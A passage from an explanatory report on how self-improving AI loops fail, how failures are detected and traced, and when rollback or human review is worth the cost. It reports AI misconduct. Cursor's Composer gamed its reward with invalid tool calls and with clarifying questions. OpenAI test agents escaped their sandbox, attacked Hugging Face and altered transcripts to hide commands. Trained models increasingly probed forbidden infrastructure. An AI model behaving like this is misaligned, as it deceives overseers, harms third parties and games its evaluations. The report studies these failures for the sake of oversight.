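Chen and Feng have since added a health check. If the detector without the proposal reproduces less than 70% of the answers known to be correct, the software ignores the gate for that round and falls back on weaker checks. This should catch a gate that scores everything as wrong, but the bug scored everything as right, so the health check would have missed it unless it ran on separate code. Testing the gate with a deliberately harmful proposal, as Soni tests his checker with broken models, would have exposed the bug in the first round.

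A working evaluation can also hide a failure in an average. In another run, the gate approved seven changes in one round, each harmless alone. Together they turned a detector that called too many real scans fake into one that let too many fakes through. Before any learning, it recognised 60% of the real scans and 99% of the fakes. At the end, it recognised 94% of the real scans but only 72% of the fakes. Overall accuracy rose from 79.5% to 83.0%, so someone who tracked only that figure would have seen an improvement. Tracking the two error rates separately would have revealed the reversal in the round it happened.

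### Training on live users

Some companies turn users' reactions directly into training data. Cursor makes a code editor that includes an AI agent called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that can release a new version every five hours. AI Beat covered this account in *The agent learns to dodge* (March 2026). Software collects users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. The new version goes through a set of tests, and the company deploys it if the results are good. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

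The loop also produced two reward hacks. One arose because the training software originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a bad score. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Nothing in the reward discouraged this, and the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if staff had not caught the pattern through monitoring and changed the reward.

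Jackson and colleagues do not say who found the first hack or how long either hack lasted. At five hours per version, a hack that goes unnoticed for a week persists through more than 30 versions.

They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users want their work done and each attempted hack therefore becomes a bug report. Their two examples support this only weakly. The first hack worked because the software discarded the interactions that should have counted against it. The second involved clarifying questions, which are often sensible, so any one user would have had little reason to object. The problem was visible only in a figure covering many users, which staff rather than users were watching.

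A drop in activity can also be an improvement. Cursor similarly trained an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, on users' live reactions. Releasing each version and collecting the next data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the model had mostly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. For Composer, staff would also need to know whether tasks still got finished after it asked so many questions.

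### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

A security incident at OpenAI is an unusually detailed case of slow detection. It arose during an evaluation of AI agents' hacking skills, so it is useful evidence of how organisations notice failures but not of much use for explaining how a learning loop produces them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking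 for a way to fool the software that scored them.

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, and they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert follows an outage, and staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
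| July 7 | Evaluations resume after staff rebuild the service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert comes in, and staff begin to stop the evaluation five and a half hours later |
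| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents with the intrusion |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise its part in it, and 22 days passed between the June alert and the shutdown of the evaluation. OpenAI's monitoring had twice picked up the agents' activity before the attack. A legal commentary in the National Law Review states that the developer did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack, which is roughly right only about the attack itself. Staff investigated both of the earlier alerts but treated the second as a compromised service to repair. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. More sensitive software would not have fixed this failure to understand what the monitoring had already found.

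OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which software examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. Its new rule for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is building software to stop an evaluation when nobody responds. By Baum and Laux's test, this moves the person from a switch towards a gate, because the activity will stop if they do nothing. It also means that a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work.

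Part of OpenAI's investigation does concern a learning loop. The company reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. In one run that contributed to the main model in the attack, attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had become more frequent as training went on, and some had earned rewards. The evidence existed before the July incident, but OpenAI didn't measure the trend until afterwards.

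Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and a combination of those signals exposed the compromise. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack material, so they used a downloadable model on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attacking agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so staff may have responded more slowly than the software. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

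Hugging Face could see the damage but could not tell that OpenAI's agents were causing it. OpenAI could see its agents misbehaving but could not see the damage, and the two companies made the connection when OpenAI reported stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. METR wants outside investigators to have much more access than a victim gets, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

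### Machines and people as monitors

Software is better than people at detecting a small rise in a kind of error that someone anticipated and set it up to count. Nobody can tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one by reading 25 cases, and few people would keep an accurate tally over a thousand. People are better at noticing a new kind of failure, because one strange example may be enough to alert them. Users and staff noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, although no launch test had measured it.

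AI models that read transcripts fall in between, since they can look for behaviour that nobody has quantified. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. These statements can both be true if they concern different copies of the logs, but a company that relies on software to read its logs needs to know which copies an agent can change.

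Even an accurate monitor can produce more alerts than people can investigate. If software wrongly flags 0.1% of 100,000 agent runs a day, staff receive 100 false alerts. Investigating them would occupy ten people full time if each alert took 48 minutes, the time allowed for a review in the earlier queue example. A team of two would have less than ten minutes per alert, and would soon get used to finding nothing. OpenAI does not say how many alerts its staff were handling on June 27. That number would help explain why they let the evaluation continue.

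## How is the cause found, and what can be undone?

An alarm shows the bank's staff that the screener is making more errors, but not why. By then the loop has usually made many more updates. Staff have to find out whether an update is responsible, and if so which one, and then decide whether to undo it, repair it or retrain the system.

### Searching through the updates

Suppose that the last version known to work is 46 updates old and that one update since then broke the screener. Staff can test the version halfway between. If it fails, the culprit is among the first 23 updates, and if it works, among the last 23. Each further test halves the list again, so a search through $n$ updates takes at most

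$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

tests. That is 6 for 46 updates and only 10 for a thousand. Programmers call this bisection and use it routinely to find the change that broke a program.

Bisection works best when the failure is reproducible. If the current version always gets a particular alert wrong and the old version always gets it right, staff can bisect using that alert alone. They have to try it on the old version first, because when the error rate has risen from 2% to 4%, perhaps half of the current errors are ones the old version would have made too.

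If answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do, staff have to compare error rates instead. Each test needs about 760 cases with known answers to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one, with a 5% risk of a mistake in either direction. If the mistakes are independent, all six tests are correct with probability $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$, so about one search in four identifies the wrong update. Using 1,530 cases per test cuts the risk of a mistake to 1% and raises the probability that all six are correct to 94%.

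More cases don't help when two updates cause the failure together. Suppose the twelfth update is harmless until the thirtieth is added. Bisection identifies the thirtieth, and removing it stops the failure, but the twelfth stays in the system, and a later update may combine with it to cause the failure again. Testing every pair among 46 updates would take 1,035 tests. Chen and Feng's detector of faked scans had an interaction of this kind among seven changes, so testing pairs would not have been enough.

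A slow decline has no single cause. If every update adds 0.05 percentage points to the error rate, 46 updates raise it from 2% to 4.3%. Bisection then identifies whichever update pushed the rate past the limit staff happened to choose.

The cause may also lie outside the loop. Before starting the search, staff can run the old version on today's cases. If it fails on those too, the cause is probably a change in the customers or the rules, not an update. At the simulated bank, this check would have pointed to the rule change, provided someone had labelled the new cases correctly.

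Robots offer fewer chances to search this way. Zhou and colleagues note that nobody can simply rerun a failed physical trial, and that a robot records only partial, noisy traces of what happened.

### Reading the change

Once a search has found the update responsible, staff still need to know what was wrong with it. If the update changed the harness, they can read the text of the change. In *Regimes*, by Yohei Nakajima, for example, a loop improves an agent that answers questions about long chat histories, mostly by editing the agent's instructions. In one run, the accepted edit corrected the agent's answers to ten of 100 test questions and broke its answers to two others.

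One of the broken questions was how many times the user had worn a new pair of shoes. The edit had added a rule that the agent should use the most recent value for questions about updated facts. The benchmark lists this question in that category, but answering it required counting. Someone who reads the edit can narrow that one rule and keep the rest. Rerunning the question without the rule would test whether the rule caused the failure.

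Staff can't read a change to weights in the same way. Bisection can identify which round of training caused the problem, but to find the harmful examples within that round, staff have to retrain the model for each test, leaving some examples out. The problem may not come from a single example, because each example shifts weights that many kinds of answers depend on.

### What a replayable log can settle

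Nakajima also built the software that his loop runs on. It records every diagnosis, draft, test result and decision in an append-only log and stores the model's responses, so it can replay a run exactly without calling the model again.

A replay shows what happened, but not what would have happened without a particular edit. Finding that out requires running the model again with the changed instructions, and its responses vary. Nakajima estimates that scores differ by 2 to 4 percentage points between runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

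The log also has to contain the right information. Two early runs saved only the overall test score, so replaying them could not recover which questions had changed. In other runs, a bug made the software install edits in a part of the system that the test never read. Those edits all scored zero, so the log looked as if no edit to the instructions could help.

Operators can remove one of Nakajima's edits and keep the others, but they can't tell from the log what they would lose. For one run, he lists gains of 8, 5, 8 and 10 points for four successive edits, a total of 31, though the agent improved by only 10. He explains that later edits reworked questions that earlier ones had already fixed. But the figures for the last edit, 11 questions fixed and one broken, match those for the whole run, so each listed gain may be relative to the original agent rather than to the previous version.

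The same match appears in another run, where the five edits to the instructions have listed gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points and the agent finished one point above where it started. The loop kept accepting edits after the improvement stopped. On either reading of the figures, someone who removed the last two edits would have to retest the agent to know how much they had recovered.

### From a bad conversation to a new version

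*CARE*, a technical report from October 2026, describes a loop with diagnosis built in. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, uses it for customer service in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper in-house model of 31 billion parameters. It first trained the model on past conversations, then put it through five rounds of the following loop.

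1. Inspection: an outside AI model looks for failures in the in-house model's live conversations. It does not see which system produced a conversation or how earlier checks rated it. A separate review challenges each finding, and a case without enough evidence counts as inconclusive.
2. Attribution: the outside model looks for the cause in the in-house model, the written policy or instructions, the tools and connecting code, the judge itself, or the infrastructure. Where feasible, the software replays the case and changes one of these at a time. If that does not isolate the cause, the case keeps an "unknown" label.
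3. Repair: the software cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, because everything after that point follows from it. An outside model then drafts the smallest correction that the information available at that moment would support, and a further check has to accept it.
4. Training: a frozen copy of the in-house model sees the diagnosis and the repair, and the model in training does not. The model in training writes its own reply, and the update moves its word probabilities towards those of the informed copy.
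5. Testing and approval: the new version handles 559 simulated cases, and the outside model inspects those conversations too. If the version at least matches its predecessor on a combined score, it serves some live customers alongside GPT-5.4. A person then decides whether to promote it.

Attributing a failure to its source keeps the loop from training the model to work around a fault in another part of the system. If the first error came from a tool, the case goes to engineers, even if the model also made mistakes later in the conversation. A working tool would not have created the situation that led to those mistakes.

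The repair step has a similar safeguard against hindsight. Suppose a status tool returned only "not picked up", and the model told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The repair may remove that claim, but it may not add an order status that emerged later. Otherwise the model would learn to state things it can't know.

In the results below, a bad case is a simulated conversation in which the inspection confirmed a failure. Satisfaction is the share of live ratings with four or five stars, compared with GPT-5.4 over the same period.

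| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad cases | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 93.00% | 6.42% | −4.57 points |
| After round 1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | −8.02 points |
| After round 2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | −4.87 points |
| After round 3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | −3.13 points |
| After round 4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | +0.34 points |
| After round 5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | +1.73 points |
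| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | |

The bad-case rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, less than half of GPT-5.4's 4.60%. Nearly all of the drop came in the first and last rounds. The rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.7% from round 1 to round 4, and differences of two or three conversations in 559 could easily be due to chance.

The last round cut the number of bad cases from about 23 to 11, but this probably overstates the improvement. The developers trained four variants in that round, with 10 to 16 bad cases each, and deployed the one with the best combined score on the same 559 cases. One inspection procedure also both finds the failures used for training and counts the bad cases afterwards, so the model may partly have learned to pass that inspection.

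Results with live customers are a more independent check. There, the last two versions did about as well as GPT-5.4, and their small leads could easily be due to chance. Engineers also fixed faults in the harness between versions, so training alone can't account for the trend across rounds. The comparison with GPT-5.4 avoids this problem because both models received each fix at the same time.

### Knowing the cause does not supply the cure

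The last round also showed that a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful update. The developers tried two more common ways of training on the same repairs. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the repaired reply. This training made the model so unstable that it produced tool calls without stopping, and it failed a preliminary test on a single case.

In direct preference optimisation, the model learns to prefer the repaired reply to the faulty one. The result was a model that passed every customer to a human in its first reply. It completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, but its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly better than that of the version Meituan deployed. A conversation that ends at once leaves little room for mistakes. The combined score exposed the problem because it gives equal weight to both measures:

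$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[A + (100 - R)\big],$$

where $A$ is the percentage of simulated cases passed and $R$ the percentage of bad cases. The failed model scored 56.61 and the deployed one 96.07.

*CARE* attributes both failures to having too little data to keep the rest of the model's behaviour from changing. The final round had 280 repaired decisions, while the initial training used the same imitation method without trouble on about fifty times as much material. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a test with more repairs. If one of the 280 repairs had been harmful, finding it by bisection would have taken up to nine training runs.

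### Who makes the diagnosis

Meituan has an outside model make the diagnosis to avoid a self-confirming loop. The in-house model is never trained to copy the outside model's wording, which reaches training only through the informed copy.

An outside model can also make its own mistakes. *CARE* does not report how often its attributions are correct, and acknowledges that wrong ones feed into training. At Argonne, software and experts agreed on which component was responsible, such as the search tool or the documentation, in 82% of exchanges. Locating the exact step should be harder, because a long conversation has many more steps than a system has components.

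A diagnosis can also mislead if its format allows only one cause. *JudgeFlow* (2026), which also tries to direct repairs to the right part of an agent, has a judge name one problematic block for each failed query. If two blocks failed only in combination, naming one would mislead whoever made the repair. Labeling the cause "unknown" produces less training material but avoids prompting repairs to parts that work.

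### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators look there for a cause. OpenAI learned from its models' reasoning that they were increasingly trying to probe forbidden infrastructure, which an error count would not have shown.

Training shapes a model's reasoning as it shapes any other output. A loop that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning will reinforce it whether or not the behaviour improves. Models can also change without anyone intending to hide anything. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning.

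The loss matters most when the reasoning looks clean. Suppose that an agent cheats in 10% of runs, and that its reasoning gives this away in 80% of them and never raises a false alarm. After reading a clean record, an investigator should put the probability of cheating at

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90} \approx 2.2\%.$$

If the reasoning reveals cheating only half the time it occurs, the probability of cheating given the same clean record is 5.3%. An open admission is still strong evidence of cheating in both cases, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of innocence in this case.

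Records that the agent cannot write are more reliable. In Meituan's simulation, a refund exists only if the simulated payment system carried it out, whatever the agent tells the customer. The altered transcripts in the Hugging Face case show why investigators need such records.

Staff can also test an explanation by experiment. If an agent's reasoning points to an unclear refund policy as the cause of an error, staff can clarify the policy and rerun the case several times. If the error persists, the unclear policy was probably not the cause, or at least not the only one.

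### Rollback, repair and retraining

| Correction | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback: restore an earlier version | A saved version that still suits current conditions | Loses the good updates made since then |
| Repair: change one part | A correct diagnosis | May interact with other parts |
| Retraining: change the weights again | Sound examples and computing time | May damage unrelated behaviour |

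Rollback is especially useful because it needs no diagnosis. Staff can restore the old version first and look for the cause while it runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If they had to find the cause first, the damage would grow while they searched.

If a rollback removes good updates from a harness, staff can later restore them one by one, though they should test the combination. If the updates were to the model's weights, staff have to train the model again. When the outside world has changed, rollback brings back a version with the old fault.

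### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier version does not reverse what the faulty one did. Refunds stay paid, and payments that a sanctions screener wrongly cleared have already gone through. Staff need a list of the affected cases so that they can contact customers or report the payments. Some of the damage may be permanent, especially with robots.

A rollback may also leave the system's memory unchanged. If staff restored the simulated customer-service agent's old instructions but left the highly rated refund in its memory, it could start giving refunds again. A complete rollback has to cover the model, the harness and the stored experience together. By then, later versions may have copied the bad entry into summaries or new tools.

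Data shaped by the faulty system is harder to remove. Adam and colleagues studied this problem in clinical models in 2020 and 2022. A model's prediction can influence what a clinician diagnoses and writes in the patient's record, and that record later becomes training data.

An invented example shows how this can obstruct a rollback. Among 1,100 patients, 100 are sick. The old model detects 90 of them and clears all the healthy patients. A bad update detects the same 90 but also flags 100 healthy patients, and clinicians accept half of these false alarms. They also diagnose the ten sick patients the model missed, so the records now list 150 patients as sick.

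| Version | Real cases detected | Detected, according to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 of 100 (90%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Faulty update | 90 of 100 (90%) | 140 of 150 (93%) |

An automatic gate that relied on these records would reject the old model, and retraining on them would teach the next model to repeat the false diagnoses. People would also be judging the faulty version by records that contain its own errors.

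If the log records which version handled each case, staff can limit the damage by setting the affected cases aside or having someone relabel them without seeing the model's answer. At the bank, 46 updates correspond to 23,000 alerts, which would take one analyst about two years to relabel at ten minutes each. Discarding them is quicker, but it also removes any rare cases that arrived in that period. Having people judge a small random sample without the model from the start takes less work than relabelling later, and it keeps some of the data independent of the model.

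### How far safety recovered

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the agents whose self-improvement had made them less safe. For the agent with a memory of coding strategies, they added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. For the agent with the rearranged workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety when picking the final answer. Both changes only partly fixed the problem.

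| Agent and measure | Before self-improvement | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals in both agents. In the tests with misleading records of past success, the instruction about memories also lowered the share of unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, compared with zero without any memory.

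Rollback would have done better on safety. The memory agent's weights never changed, so deleting the strategies would return it to refusing 99.4% of malicious requests. But the agent would also lose whatever it had learned from them about fixing bugs. Shao and colleagues wanted a repair that kept this learning, which is harder, and adding one sentence was not enough.

The model that had trained on its own programming tasks recovered least. A short round of safety training raised its rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Here too, restoring the old weights would undo the loss completely, but it would also remove the new programming skill.

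A more specific instruction had a much larger effect on agents that import software from the internet. When Shao and colleagues told the agents to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, the share of malicious projects rejected rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for another. Both models still failed to reject nearly a third of the malicious projects. All the test projects contained malicious code, so the test did not measure how many harmless ones the agents would reject.

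### Steering the loop or choosing an earlier version

If repairs recover so little, it may be better to let a loop finish and then choose the best version it produced. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) compared this with intervening while the loop runs. Their loop, developed at Massachusetts General Hospital, rewrites the instructions a language model uses to find a symptom in clinical notes. It started with only the symptom's name and ran for seven rounds. The researchers used 200 notes to develop the instructions and another 200 to test them.

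They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of cases correctly found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed cases. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that finds no cases scores 0.

The loop tended to overcorrect. Trying to reduce false alarms made it miss more cases, and then trying to find those cases brought the false alarms back. For brain fog after Covid, which appeared in only 3% of notes, versions 3 and 6 found no cases. Their accuracy was still 95% to 97% because nearly every note was negative. The failure came and went, which can make bisection unreliable, because the method assumes that every version after the first broken one is also broken.

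The loop already had a kind of rollback. If a version scored worse on the development notes than the one before it, the loop went back to the earlier one and tried to improve that instead. The first intervention added an AI "guiding agent" that stopped the loop when results failed to improve and sent it in a new direction. The second added a selector that picked the version with the best development score after all seven rounds.

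| Symptom | F1 of first version | F1 of last version | F1 with guiding agent | F1 of selected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Selection did better than the guiding agent for two symptoms and equally well for the third. With the guiding agent, the brain-fog classifier scored 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the test notes, so it had overfitted to the development notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that intervention made the swings worse, but the paper itself reports smaller swings on the development notes and more overfitting.

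The result is weaker evidence for selection than it first appears, because the selector chose the first version for every symptom. Stopping after one round would have given the same scores. For brain fog, the second version would have scored 0.44 on the test notes, but selecting by development score missed it. Only about six of the 200 test notes mentioned brain fog, so a few notes could change that score a lot.

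The study also provides little evidence about human intervention. The guiding agent relied on the same development notes as the loop and brought no new information. A clinician could have pointed out that patients with brain fog often describe trouble finding words, which might have helped.

Selection can only return a version that already exists. At the bank, every version from before the rule change applies the old rule, so even the best would keep raising the false alarms that staff wanted to stop.

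## When is slower learning with legible failures the better choice?

A human gate takes time and money on every update but helps only when an update is harmful. It can still be worthwhile, because repairs often recover little of what a harmful update destroyed, and a rollback can't reverse a payment that has already gone out. The choice depends mainly on how much harm a bad update does, how soon staff can remove it, and how much of the harm is permanent.

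### A rule for deciding

This example compares two versions of the same loop, both with the same automatic test. The fast version immediately deploys every update that passes, while the slow version has a person review it first. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Chance that an update is harmful | 5% |
| $h$ | Harm per day while a harmful update is live | $10,000 |
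| $T_a$ | Days until staff remove it, without the human gate | 4 |
| $T_g$ | Days until staff remove it, with the human gate | 2 |
| $pL$ | Expected irreversible loss from a harmful update | $0 or $200,000 |
| $c$ | Share of harmful updates the reviewer catches | 70% |
| $b$ | Benefit per day of a good update | $1,000 |
| $H$ | Useful life of a good update, in days | 30 |
| $d$ | Days that review takes | 5 |
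| $r$ | Share of good updates the reviewer refuses | 10% |
| $k$ | Cost of one review | $500 |

Without the gate, a harmful update costs $hT_a + pL$. With it, only a share $1-c$ of harmful updates goes live, and each of those costs $hT_g + pL$. A good update earns $bH$ in the fast loop. In the slow loop it starts $d$ days late and earns $b(H-d)$, provided that the reviewer accepts it. The gate therefore pays when

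$$q\big[(hT_a+pL)-(1-c)(hT_g+pL)\big] > (1-q)\,b\,\big[H-(1-r)(H-d)\big]+k.$$

The left side is the harm the gate prevents per update, and the right side is what the gate costs. If no loss is irreversible, the gate prevents $1,700 of harm and costs $7,625, so the fast loop is better. With an expected irreversible loss of $200,000, the gate prevents $8,700 and is worth having. But if reviewers catch only 20% of the harmful updates, perhaps because they have too many to read, the gate prevents only $3,200, which is less than it costs.

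Delay accounts for $4,750 of the gate's cost, refused improvements for $2,375 and the reviewer's time for only $500. A company that spends less time on the review itself therefore reduces only the smallest of these costs. Hiring more reviewers so that updates wait one day instead of five would save $3,420 per update. But if no loss is irreversible, even an instant review would cost $3,350, about twice as much as the losses it prevents.

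With the other values unchanged, the gate breaks even when the expected irreversible loss is about $169,000. If the expected loss is $200,000, the gate breaks even when reviewers catch about 60% of harmful updates. Few companies know their reviewers' catch rate, though they could measure it by slipping known bad updates into the review queue.

The irreversible loss is much harder to estimate. An expected loss of $200,000 could mean a 1% chance of losing $20 million. If the true chance is 0.5%, the gate prevents only $5,200 in expected losses and no longer pays for itself. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.5%, staff would need to see about 600 harmful updates without such a loss. If 5% of updates are harmful, that would take about 12,000 updates. The decision to use a gate therefore usually depends on a judgement about what could go wrong.

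### What legibility adds

The rule gives the slow loop a shorter repair time on the assumption that its failures are easier to trace. Someone has read each change and written down why it passed, and changes go live one at a time, so staff know where to look. Legibility is worth more when the reviewer catches fewer harmful updates. Halving the repair time would save $1,000 per update if the reviewer caught no harmful updates, but only $300 if the reviewer caught 70% of them, because fewer would be left to repair.

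A fast loop can also have legible failures. Suppose it changes only the harness, in small edits with a complete log, and staff can remove harmful updates in two days, as they do with the gated loop. With the expected loss of $200,000, the harm that the human gate prevents drops from $8,700 to $7,700, barely more than the gate costs. It makes sense to try this cheaper improvement before paying for a reviewer, though it is harder to do in a loop that changes weights.

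Understanding a failure can also prevent the next one. Suppose harmful updates have five separate causes, each responsible for one bad update per hundred updates. If staff find and remove one cause, $q$ falls from 5% to 4%. That saves $2,400 per update in the fast loop with the $200,000 loss, or $240,000 over the next hundred updates. It saves $660 per update behind the gate. If staff only restore the old version, $q$ stays at 5%, and the loop may well propose the same bad change again.

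### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. They showed that comparing expected benefits with expected costs favours irreversible action too much if better information is on the way. The comparison leaves out the value of keeping the choice open until that information arrives, which economists call option value.

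Suppose that the bank's loop proposes to delete the ownership documents behind old alerts. Deleting them would save $100,000, unless the regulator asks for them, in which case the bank would lose $300,000. The bank puts the chance of a request at 20%, and the regulator will announce its decision in a month. The expected value of deleting now is

$$0.8 \times 100{,}000 - 0.2 \times 300{,}000 = \$20{,}000.$$

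This is positive, so a simple comparison favours the update. But if the bank gives up $10,000 of the savings by waiting, it can delete the documents only if the regulator doesn't want them. The expected value of waiting is $0.8 \times 90{,}000 = \$72{,}000$.

The advantage of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If the regulator were not going to announce anything, the bank would face the same gamble a month later with less to gain. Similarly, holding an update in a reviewer's queue for five days has no option value if nobody tests it during that time.

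Making the change reversible can be better than waiting. The bank could move the documents to a cheap archive, which saves $95,000 if the regulator never asks for them and loses $10,000 overall if it does. Archiving them now has an expected value of $74,000, slightly more than waiting. A loop's designers have the same choice whenever an update would delete, overwrite or send something. Delaying a deletion or limiting payments may cost less than a reviewer.

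### Failures that spread before anyone can act

Quick repair is useful only if the harm builds up slowly enough to interrupt. The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing in 1984 after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, called a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect, and tightly coupled if a fault in one part quickly reaches the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out a mistake. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, however careful the staff.

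If a bad update does all its damage in the first hour, it doesn't matter whether repair takes two days or four. The harm then belongs under $pL$ in the decision rule, and only stopping the update beforehand helps. A loop can also create tight coupling by running fast. In a loop as fast as Cursor's, a fault can affect several later versions before anyone has judged the one that introduced it.

A staged rollout can provide slack without a reviewer. If an update initially handles 1% of cases, a harm of $10,000 a day becomes about $100 a day, and staff have longer to notice it. Soak periods and spending limits work similarly.

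Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts that can fail and interact. The broken gate in Chen and Feng's loop, which approved everything for a day, is a small example. Other researchers have questioned his pessimism by pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but seldom have serious accidents. Those organisations invest heavily in training and spare capacity, which an overloaded review team doesn't have.

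### Learners that ask for help

A learner that improves by trial and error may have to try actions that turn out to be fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice.

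Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, if none has happened before. The learner tries to maximise the probability of avoiding it throughout,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

Small constant risks become serious over many steps. A learner that is 99.99% safe at every step has only a 61% chance of completing 5,000 steps without a failure. The risk per step therefore has to shrink as the learner goes on, because a low average risk is not enough.

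The learner can carry advice over from one situation to a similar one. This assumes that following the mentor's advice for situation $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the chance of safety by at most a constant times the distance between the two. Still, in the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

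If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm, the learner can ask for help less and less often while its total extra risk compared with the mentor's goes to zero. The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to also earning a high reward in an environment that never resets.

These are statements about the very long run. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the learner's total shortfall compared with the mentor grows with the number of steps $T$ as

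$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving aside the bound's other factors, halving the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. Actual learners may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't tell a company when it can safely dismiss the mentor.

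The guarantees also compare the learner only with its mentor. If the mentor overlooks a danger, the learner may copy the mistake. In the 2024 model the mentor's policy never changes, so the result wouldn't apply to the simulated bank, where the right answer to the same alert changed overnight. The theory does support directing human attention to unfamiliar cases, where the learner's experience is a poor guide.

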